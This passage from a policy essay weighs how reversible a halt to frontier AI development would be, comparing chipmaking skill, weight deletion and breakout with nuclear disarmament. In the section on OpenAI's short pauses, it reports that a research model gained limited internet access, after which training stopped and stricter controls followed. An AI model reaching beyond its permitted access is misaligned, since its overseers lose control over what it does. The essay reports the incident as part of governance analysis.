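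Annual rates may also make progress look steadier than it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale, at the size of 2023 models) to a single change. Developers replaced an older type of network, which read text one word at a time, with the transformer, which processes many words at once. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size and the amount of data. If future progress is equally uneven, a small group working in secret during a halt might find nothing for ten years, or might make one discovery that cuts its training time to a fraction of what it was.

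Both of those improvements are described in published papers, so a halt would not erase them. But some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by modern standards, the decade's total gain might have been only 20-fold. A group with few chips can't assume it would get the full benefit of methods that companies developed for very large runs.

Chips can also accumulate while training is on hold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a laboratory will have more of it when it resumes and will reach later milestones faster than it would have at its old speed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between rivals, the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 after both sides have complied for two years. The 12 months is an assumption, so the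 fall of about half is more informative than the number of months. A bomb programme has no real equivalent to this build-up unless the country keeps producing fissile material for other purposes.

If the computation available for the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year through a two-year halt, a developer could afterwards complete the 29-day run in little more than a day. Growth would probably be slower than that, because companies have little reason to buy so many chips if they can't train new models with them, though they might still buy a great many to run the models they already have.

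### Chipmaking as a craft

The calculations so far assume that chips would be available. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, people would have to relearn chipmaking, which is much more like bomb-making than programming is.

Chip factories build circuits on silicon in hundreds of steps over months. A tiny impurity or slight misalignment at any step can ruin the result, and engineers may not discover the fault until much later. In *How Technology Grows*, the technology analyst Dan Wang uses the term "process knowledge" for what they learn from this work. He thinks somebody who had detailed instructions but had never made a chip would probably "make a mess". He sees a new tool or patent mainly as a sign that the people who produced it have become more skilled.

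Intel, for many years the leading American chipmaker, had a policy called "Copy Exactly!" When a process worked in one factory, its engineers reproduced it in the next down to details such as the length of pipes, because they could not always tell which details mattered. The builders of the TEA laser had the same problem, but Intel could get round it by copying, as long as one working factory existed.

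Very few companies have the most advanced chipmaking skills. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It prints their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. If one of these companies closed and its staff dispersed, no competitor could train new workers in its skills.

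TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona suggests how long it takes to transfer chipmaking skill under good conditions. Construction began in 2021, and the company planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed this to 2025 because there were not enough workers with the expertise to install the equipment. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, and had already trained newly hired American engineers there. The factory began volume production at the end of 2024, and TSMC reported that about the same share of its chips worked as in Taiwan.

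The factory took nearly four years, although TSMC already knew the process, could buy every machine and had thousands of experienced people. Permits and construction took up part of that time. The outcome still fits Collins's findings about the laser, because experienced people brought the skill with them, and it transferred very well once they arrived.

China has had to do without ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing people with knowledge of the project, that a team in Shenzhen including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though some of Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and it took nearly two decades before its machines were used to make commercial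 chips.

If the report is right, China could shorten that considerably, as later bomb programmes should have been able to do. Its engineers know the machine is possible, and some have worked on one. Export controls also account for some of the remaining delay, alongside missing skill, because they stop China from buying the best components, including mirrors from Zeiss.

A halt to AI development would not necessarily endanger the knowledge of how to make advanced chips. The factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops, so their engineers would stay in practice even if nobody made another AI chip. Some specialised work might lapse, such as joining processors to the very fast memory that large models need. The world would lose the main skill only if it gave up advanced chips altogether, a far greater sacrifice than giving up frontier models.

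### Four kinds of loss

How long rebuilding takes therefore depends on what has been lost. The table compares four cases, each assuming a rich government or company in a hurry. The nuclear estimates draw on past programmes, which rarely lost just one thing at a time. The AI estimates are more speculative because nobody has had to rebuild a frontier model after a halt.

In the first case, the experts have died, but their successors have complete records, working plants and a supply of chips or fissile material. Pakistan is the closest nuclear parallel. In the second, the experts are still available, but all records, including saved model weights, are gone. Britain's bomb-makers were in a similar position in 1947, though they also had to produce plutonium. In the third, only the finished products are gone, so the experts, plants, chips and fissile material remain. In the United States, comparable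 work has taken from four months, for a new design in 1974, to eighteen years, for a plutonium core after Rocky Flats closed. In the fourth, all the knowledge remains, but the means of production are gone.

| What is lost and what remains | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts gone, records kept | Several years for a simple bomb, and perhaps ten or more for advanced warheads | Minutes to run a saved model, probably months to repeat an old training run, and longer to improve on it |
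| Records gone, experts kept | Probably one to three years if fissile material is available | Months to rewrite the code and collect the data, plus the training run |
| Warheads dismantled or weights deleted, papers kept | Months if the plants still work, years if they have closed | One month to several, mostly for training |
| Everything kept except fissile material, or chips and factories | About three to five years, as in the fastest early programmes | About four years if the makers of chipmaking machines survive, and perhaps more than ten if they don't; saved models could run slowly on ordinary computers meanwhile |

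## What the difference means for keeping or ending an AI halt

A halt to AI development could be reversible in two senses. The parties might be able to resume together when they chose, as supporters of a temporary pause hope. Or one party might be able to resume alone and get ahead before the others could respond. Arms control specialists call this breakout, and every agreement to hold back a technology has to guard against it.

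A company that keeps its weights, code and records can restart on the day a halt agreement ends, but it can also restart in secret before then. Destroying the files would slow down a company that cheated, and also everyone else's restart once the danger had passed. Nuclear strategists have argued about a similar trade-off since 1946.

### Deterrence without bombs

In 1946, the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed putting dangerous nuclear plants under international control. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other governments could seize theirs and build bombs too. In *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* (Ford, 2010), Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, traces to this report the idea that the ability to make nuclear weapons might deter a government even when nobody has any.

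Jonathan Schell based a plan for disarmament on this idea in *The Abolition* (1984). Two years earlier he had argued that nobody could get rid of the knowledge of how to make the bomb, and now he proposed to rely on that knowledge. The nuclear powers would dismantle their weapons but stay able to make more, so a government tempted to cheat would know that its rivals would soon have bombs as well. A reviewer for Peace Calendar explained that the plan was attractive because it would put months or years, instead of a moment, between the world and annihilation. Lord Zuckerman, a former scientific adviser to the British government, complained in The New York Review of Books that Schell was only telling the superpowers to "agree to agree". A reader wrote to the same magazine that Zuckerman had ignored the real argument, which was that countries could deter one another without having the weapons.

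The economist Thomas Schelling thought a world like this would be more dangerous than one with a few nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he recalled asking in the 1970s whether India, which had exploded one device, "had" the bomb. He compared the question to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It didn't really, he said, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The important question about any country is how many weapons it could produce and how soon.

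If a major war seemed likely, Schelling expected every capable government to start building nuclear weapons, because each would assume the others were doing the same. He thought a responsible government would probably have hidden some fissile material beforehand, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. The first country to finish could bomb its rivals' facilities and demand their surrender. He pointed out that there were no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet within six years one of the countries at war had invented and used them. He suggested that rivals in a crisis might agree to rebuild small arsenals together, under inspection, but he didn't count on it.

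Schelling's fears depend on short rebuilding times. He thought India might need only a few weeks to rebuild, because it had recently made weapons and could keep its people and supplies ready. If nobody had designed or built a bomb for two generations, a race would begin much more slowly.

### Skills that fade at different speeds

Ford began studying Schell's idea hoping it would make disarmament acceptable to military planners, but he ended up doubtful. One of his doubts was about skill. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), he accepted that people can't erase the knowledge of how to make the bomb, but he distinguished many levels of that knowledge. A crude bomb requires far less of it than a warhead that has to fit inside a missile and separate from it cleanly above the atmosphere. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that if nobody in the workforce had built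 or tested the old American designs, reproducing them quickly and reliably "might scarcely be possible at all", according to a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus.

The skill would also fade faster in some countries than in others. Ford expected democracies to have trouble paying year after year for a weapons programme that made no weapons, while dictatorships would probably find it easier. In *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, he points out that a country expecting to rebuild more slowly than its rival has a reason to start sooner in a crisis.

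*Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability* (Ford, 2011) considers how governments would try to avoid rebuilding their weapons more slowly than their rivals. They might choose designs that were quick to assemble and make some of the parts in advance. Poorer countries might improvise unsafe weapons. An enemy would also have many more ways to stop a weapon that its owner had taken apart. To remove the threat of a missile submarine on patrol, an enemy has to destroy the submarine or its missiles, which is hard. If the warhead is in pieces, the missile in storage and the submarine in port, the enemy can attack any step needed to put them back together.

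A country might rebuild nuclear weapons even if it expected its rivals to do the same. Ford gives the example of a weak country that fears a neighbour's overwhelming conventional army. It might prefer a world in which everyone has nuclear weapons to one in which it has to face that army without them.

American experience with nuclear testing suggests that it is hard to keep an unused skill ready. A 1993 presidential directive required the government to be able to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months. According to Ritchie, the Nevada test site ran exercises and kept a list of retired specialists. But a 2021 report by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, said that testing would have to be "reinvented,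 not simply resumed", which is almost exactly how MacKenzie and Spinardi described uninvention.

The Department of Energy was more optimistic. In 2017 it allowed six to ten months for a simple test with some procedures waived, and five years for one that would help develop a new capability. The gap between these figures fits Ford's point about levels of knowledge. Ritchie concludes that people should be sceptical of plans to keep a dormant weapons programme ready in a disarmed world. If he is right, the deterrent Schell proposed would not be reliable for long, and the races Schelling feared would slow with every decade.

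### Warning time and head start

To see when forgetting would make a halt safer, suppose country A starts rebuilding in secret. Country B finds out some time later and starts rebuilding at once.

warning time = A's rebuilding time − time to detection

head start = time to detection + B's rebuilding time − A's rebuilding time

The warning time is how long B has to stop A by other means, such as sanctions or sabotage. The head start is how long A would be the only country with the weapon. The figures in the table are invented, with detection time fixed at four months.

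| Situation | A's rebuilding time | B's rebuilding time | Warning time | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their skills | 6 months | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Both forget equally | 5 years | 5 years | 4 years 8 months | 4 months |
| B forgets faster | 3 years | 8 years | 2 years 8 months | 5 years 4 months |

When the two countries forget equally, the rebuilding times cancel out and the head start depends only on how long detection takes. Forgetting helps because B then has years instead of weeks to act. The friction that MacKenzie and Spinardi described would add stability in this way. Schell instead wanted every country to stay ready, because he needed the head start to be too short for anyone to exploit.

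If B forgets faster, it still gets a useful warning, but if it fails to stop A it will spend more than five years at A's mercy. To finish at the same time as A, B would have to start five years before A does. It might do so on suspicion alone, and A might then start in response. Cheating makes such unequal forgetting more likely, because a country that secretly keeps a design team in practice will forget more slowly than one that honours the agreement.

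Forgetting therefore stabilises a halt if both sides lose their skills at a similar rate and each can detect what the other is doing, but it is dangerous if one side can secretly keep its skills.

### Unmaking a weapon or abandoning it

Ritchie thinks disarmament has to unmake more than skill. The materials, institutions and beliefs behind the weapons also need constant work and money, and they support one another. He borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which people stop making a technology but still have everything they need to resume, and strong decline, in which the skills and materials are gone.

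He sees this beginning in the United States in the 1990s. Nobody had decided to give up the bomb, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in it, ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers, and plants closed because they were unsafe. The government had to intervene to keep a weak decline from becoming a strong one. In the same decade, it helped dismantle some of the Soviet weapons complex. Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from retired warheads and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Diluting the uranium was harder to reverse than storing the warheads, because anyone who wanted it back for weapons would have to enrich it again.

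Ritchie accepts that a country determined enough could probably always rearm, so he treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. He thinks disarmament is hardest to reverse when people come to find nuclear weapons unacceptable, as they do slavery. He quotes MacKenzie's description of a world that has uninvented the car. It has no car factories, petrol or roads, and nobody alive has ever driven. Its libraries might still have books on motor mechanics, but people are satisfied with another way of getting around.

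Some people think that satisfaction matters much more than whether anyone has forgotten how to build an engine. Countries can abandon a weapon they know how to make. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig made this argument in an interview for *The Irreversibility Paradox* (Rodgers and Williams, 2023). Four nuclear powers have stopped making fissile material for weapons without any treaty requiring it, and Podvig says this is because they don't need more. *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (Ford, 2024) gives examples that fit this view. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear weapons programmes as they replaced military dictatorships with democracies. South Africa dismantled its bombs when apartheid was ending and the threat its government had feared was disappearing.

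This probably better explains why countries have kept to restraint so far, since none of them had time to forget much. But abandonment protects nobody if demand returns. The four countries in Podvig's example also have large stocks of fissile material from the Cold War, which makes it easy to stop producing more.

Governments usually insist on being able to leave the agreements they sign. Most arms control treaties let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Rodgers and Williams compared six agreements and concluded that the more flexible ones lasted longer, partly because they were easier to accept at home. Six is a small sample, and the only agreement they describe as still in force and working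 fairly well is the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union joined that treaty and secretly went on developing biological weapons, so the fact that a treaty has lasted for decades does not show that all its members have complied with it.

AI seems a long way from being abandoned. Most people never use a nuclear weapon or feel its absence, but a great many use AI every day, and companies earn money by improving it. A halt would therefore have to hold while people still wanted what it prohibited.

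### OpenAI's short pauses

The clearest recent examples of restraint in AI each lasted about two weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. On 20 September the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

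OpenAI had almost nothing to rebuild after either pause, because its staff had taken little time off and it still had its weights, code and chips. This probably made the pauses easier to agree to, since a company that stops for eleven days and loses only eleven days risks little. Ford makes a similar argument about American disarmament after the Cold War. The government stored some retired warheads in case relations with Russia got worse again, and he thinks it would have reduced its deployed forces much more slowly without that reserve.

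The pauses were useful because OpenAI came back with stricter controls. But the company could end them whenever it liked, and its competitors had not agreed to stop. The pauses are evidence that an AI developer can restart easily after a short break, but they provide very little evidence about whether rivals could keep one another from restarting.

### What the proposed halts would slow down

The most detailed proposal for a long halt is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It is meant to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, AI substantially better than people at every mental task, until they can do it safely, which might take decades. They wanted the United States and China to lead it together and other countries to join. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only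 those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. Developers could give existing models up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility.

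Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a group that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. A secret cluster of a thousand H100s, running at the same speed per chip, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than twelve days. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a cluster of that size. They expect one with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and probably one with 10,000 as well.

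They also want to restrict research, because better methods would gradually defeat the limits on chips. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, as they assume, after four years 16 chips could do in nine days what had taken the same chips two years.

The treaty would therefore slow the invention of better models and make it harder to gather chips in secret. It would let people keep existing weights and go on using current models. Factories could still make AI chips if inspectors tracked the chips. A government that expelled the inspectors and took over the data centres on its territory would have everything it needed for a large training run, which might take a month or less.

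Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. They say that if governments got rid of AI chips and the industry that makes them, breakout might take a decade or more. They decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI and thought governments would be more likely to accept a milder treaty. Instead, their treaty relies on other countries to notice and stop a breakout. Gathering the chips in known places makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable.

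Over several decades, the research restrictions would also cause skills to be lost, because those who knew how to invent new training methods would retire and nobody could lawfully take over their work. The permitted runs would keep some engineers in practice, though, much as stewardship does for weapons designers. That could be valuable, because the treaty is supposed to end. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting it, including a record of success in making AI safe and a cautious development project under global monitoring, and that project would need skilled people to run it.

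The draft may already be out of date in one respect. It controls training rather than the use of existing models, and Scher and colleagues warn that this won't be enough once a model can do a substantial part of AI development itself. METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that developers are close to this point or have already reached it. A treaty signed now might also have to control how people use saved models.

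A proposal published in September 2026 would go further and destroy some of them. It follows the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would set limits on AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. A model counts as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help somebody carry out a biological attack. Nobody can forecast AI progress accurately, so the author prefers a three-year target, which might still leave one year if the estimate proves too high. A one-year target might leave only four months.

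Governments could reach this target by permitting strong models and few chips, or weaker models and more chips. The strength of the permitted models matters because a stronger model helps researchers build the next one, so the last stage of development is likely to be the fastest. A stock of enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more. The author is inclined to think that governments should destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

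This proposal does target the skill stored in weights, but deletion alone can't achieve much. Its author puts the best open models only six to eight months behind the leading private ones, and a team planning a breakout could start from the open models. The people who trained the deleted models would also remember much of what they did. A team with few chips might need longer than eight months to close that gap, but most of the two or three years would have to come from the limits on chips.

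The limits would change with events. If somebody published a much more efficient training method, governments might order another model destroyed or reduce the number of chips anyone could hold. Honest companies would lose something each time, while a cheat would keep its copies. A margin of safety also lasts only as long as the limits behind it, as the Iran deal shows. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran no longer keeps to the deal's central limits.

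The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, wants AI development to continue much more slowly. Its July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in different countries would advance slowly and disclose "everything but the model weights", as co-author Daniel Kokotajlo put it, so that outsiders could check their work.

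Under this plan, engineers would stay in practice and each company would keep its weights and chips, so no know-how would be lost. The disclosures would make cheating easier to detect, but they would also put into writing much of what companies now keep secret, which would help others catch up. That trade-off might be acceptable, because if every party knows roughly the same things, none can expect a long head start, which was Schell's condition for stability.

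| Proposal | What it would slow down | What a party that broke out would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Research into better methods, and gathering chips in secret | Existing weights, declared data centres, chip factories and published papers |
| September 2026 | Large training runs, and progress from the best private models | Open models, published papers, experts' memories and any hidden copies |
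| AI Futures Project | New development | Its own weights and chips, and more knowledge of its rivals' methods |

Schell's deterrent might not work for AI, depending on what governments fear. If they fear a rival's military or economic advantage, each has a reason to stay able to catch up, and knowing that others could catch up might discourage cheating. Scher and colleagues, however, think superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. If so, building a second one would be no defence against the first. The head start would hardly matter, and safety would depend on having enough warning to stop the work before anyone finished.

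### Giving up the option to resume

One objection to deleting weights is that the models may be useful and the parties might want them back. Scher and colleagues mostly avoid this objection by letting people keep using existing models. The objection is stronger against the September proposal, which would destroy some of the most capable models ever made.

Two governments may be able to keep a model that neither can use alone. Engineers could encrypt the weights, destroy the readable copies and divide the key between the governments. One way to divide it is to add a long random number to the key, then give the random number to one government and the total to the other. Each number is useless by itself, but subtracting the random number from the total recovers the key. Together, the governments could restore the model in a day or so.

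Schelling discussed a similar idea, storing nuclear warheads under international supervision and away from their missiles. He worried that this would make the weapons easier to disable, because an enemy could attack the missiles, the central store or the routes between them. Encrypted weights don't have that weakness, because their owners can keep copies in as many places as they like. But dividing the key doesn't stop anyone from using an unencrypted copy made beforehand, and inspectors cannot prove that no such copy exists.

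A hidden copy would produce the unequal case in the earlier table. The country that kept one could run the model again within minutes, while the country that deleted everything would have to train a replacement. Deletion could therefore make a halt less stable between governments that distrust each other. The size of this effect depends on how far the hidden model is ahead of the best open one. A lead of a few months might not be worth the risk of discovery, but a lead of several years would be very tempting.

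### Checking that nobody is doing research

Inspectors can look for large data centres, but they can't directly observe research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the restrictions would have to cover a fairly wide range of AI work. They propose to verify the restrictions by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

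Their plan depends on tacit knowledge. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so inspectors would have a list of people to interview. They would have no such list if anyone could learn the skills from a textbook. But the list becomes less useful as AI models get better at research, because a government could use copies of a saved model instead of hiring people whom others were watching.

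These checks would probably work better against a big programme than against five people who trusted one another. A small group would still need chips to test its ideas, but it could do a lot with 16 of them. Watching researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues respond that governments can define these powers narrowly and share control of them, and that a race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power in far fewer hands. That reply will persuade people who already think somebody is likely to build superintelligence soon. People who doubt this will think the surveillance is sure to do some harm and may bring no benefit.

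### The models that everyone already has

A halt can't take back what is already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues don't think governments could stop people from using these models, so they would try only to prevent large modifications. Anyone who breaks the halt can therefore start from at least the best open model, along with published papers and code.

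Supporters of a halt can reply that it would stop the floor from rising. This is a good argument for halting early, because the floor stays where it was when the halt began. Every strong model a company releases before then makes a later breakout quicker, and governments can do little to reverse this effect except reduce the number of chips.

The floor does help stability in one way, because it is the same for everyone. A country that had honestly lost its own models and experts would not have to start from nothing if a rival broke out of the agreement. Both could download an open model and ask it for help. Unfortunately, so could countries that had never joined. Ford worried about a disarmed world in which a great many countries could build nuclear weapons and each had to watch all the others. Fissile material and the plants that make it limit how many countries can build those weapons,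 but for AI the limit would have to come from chips.
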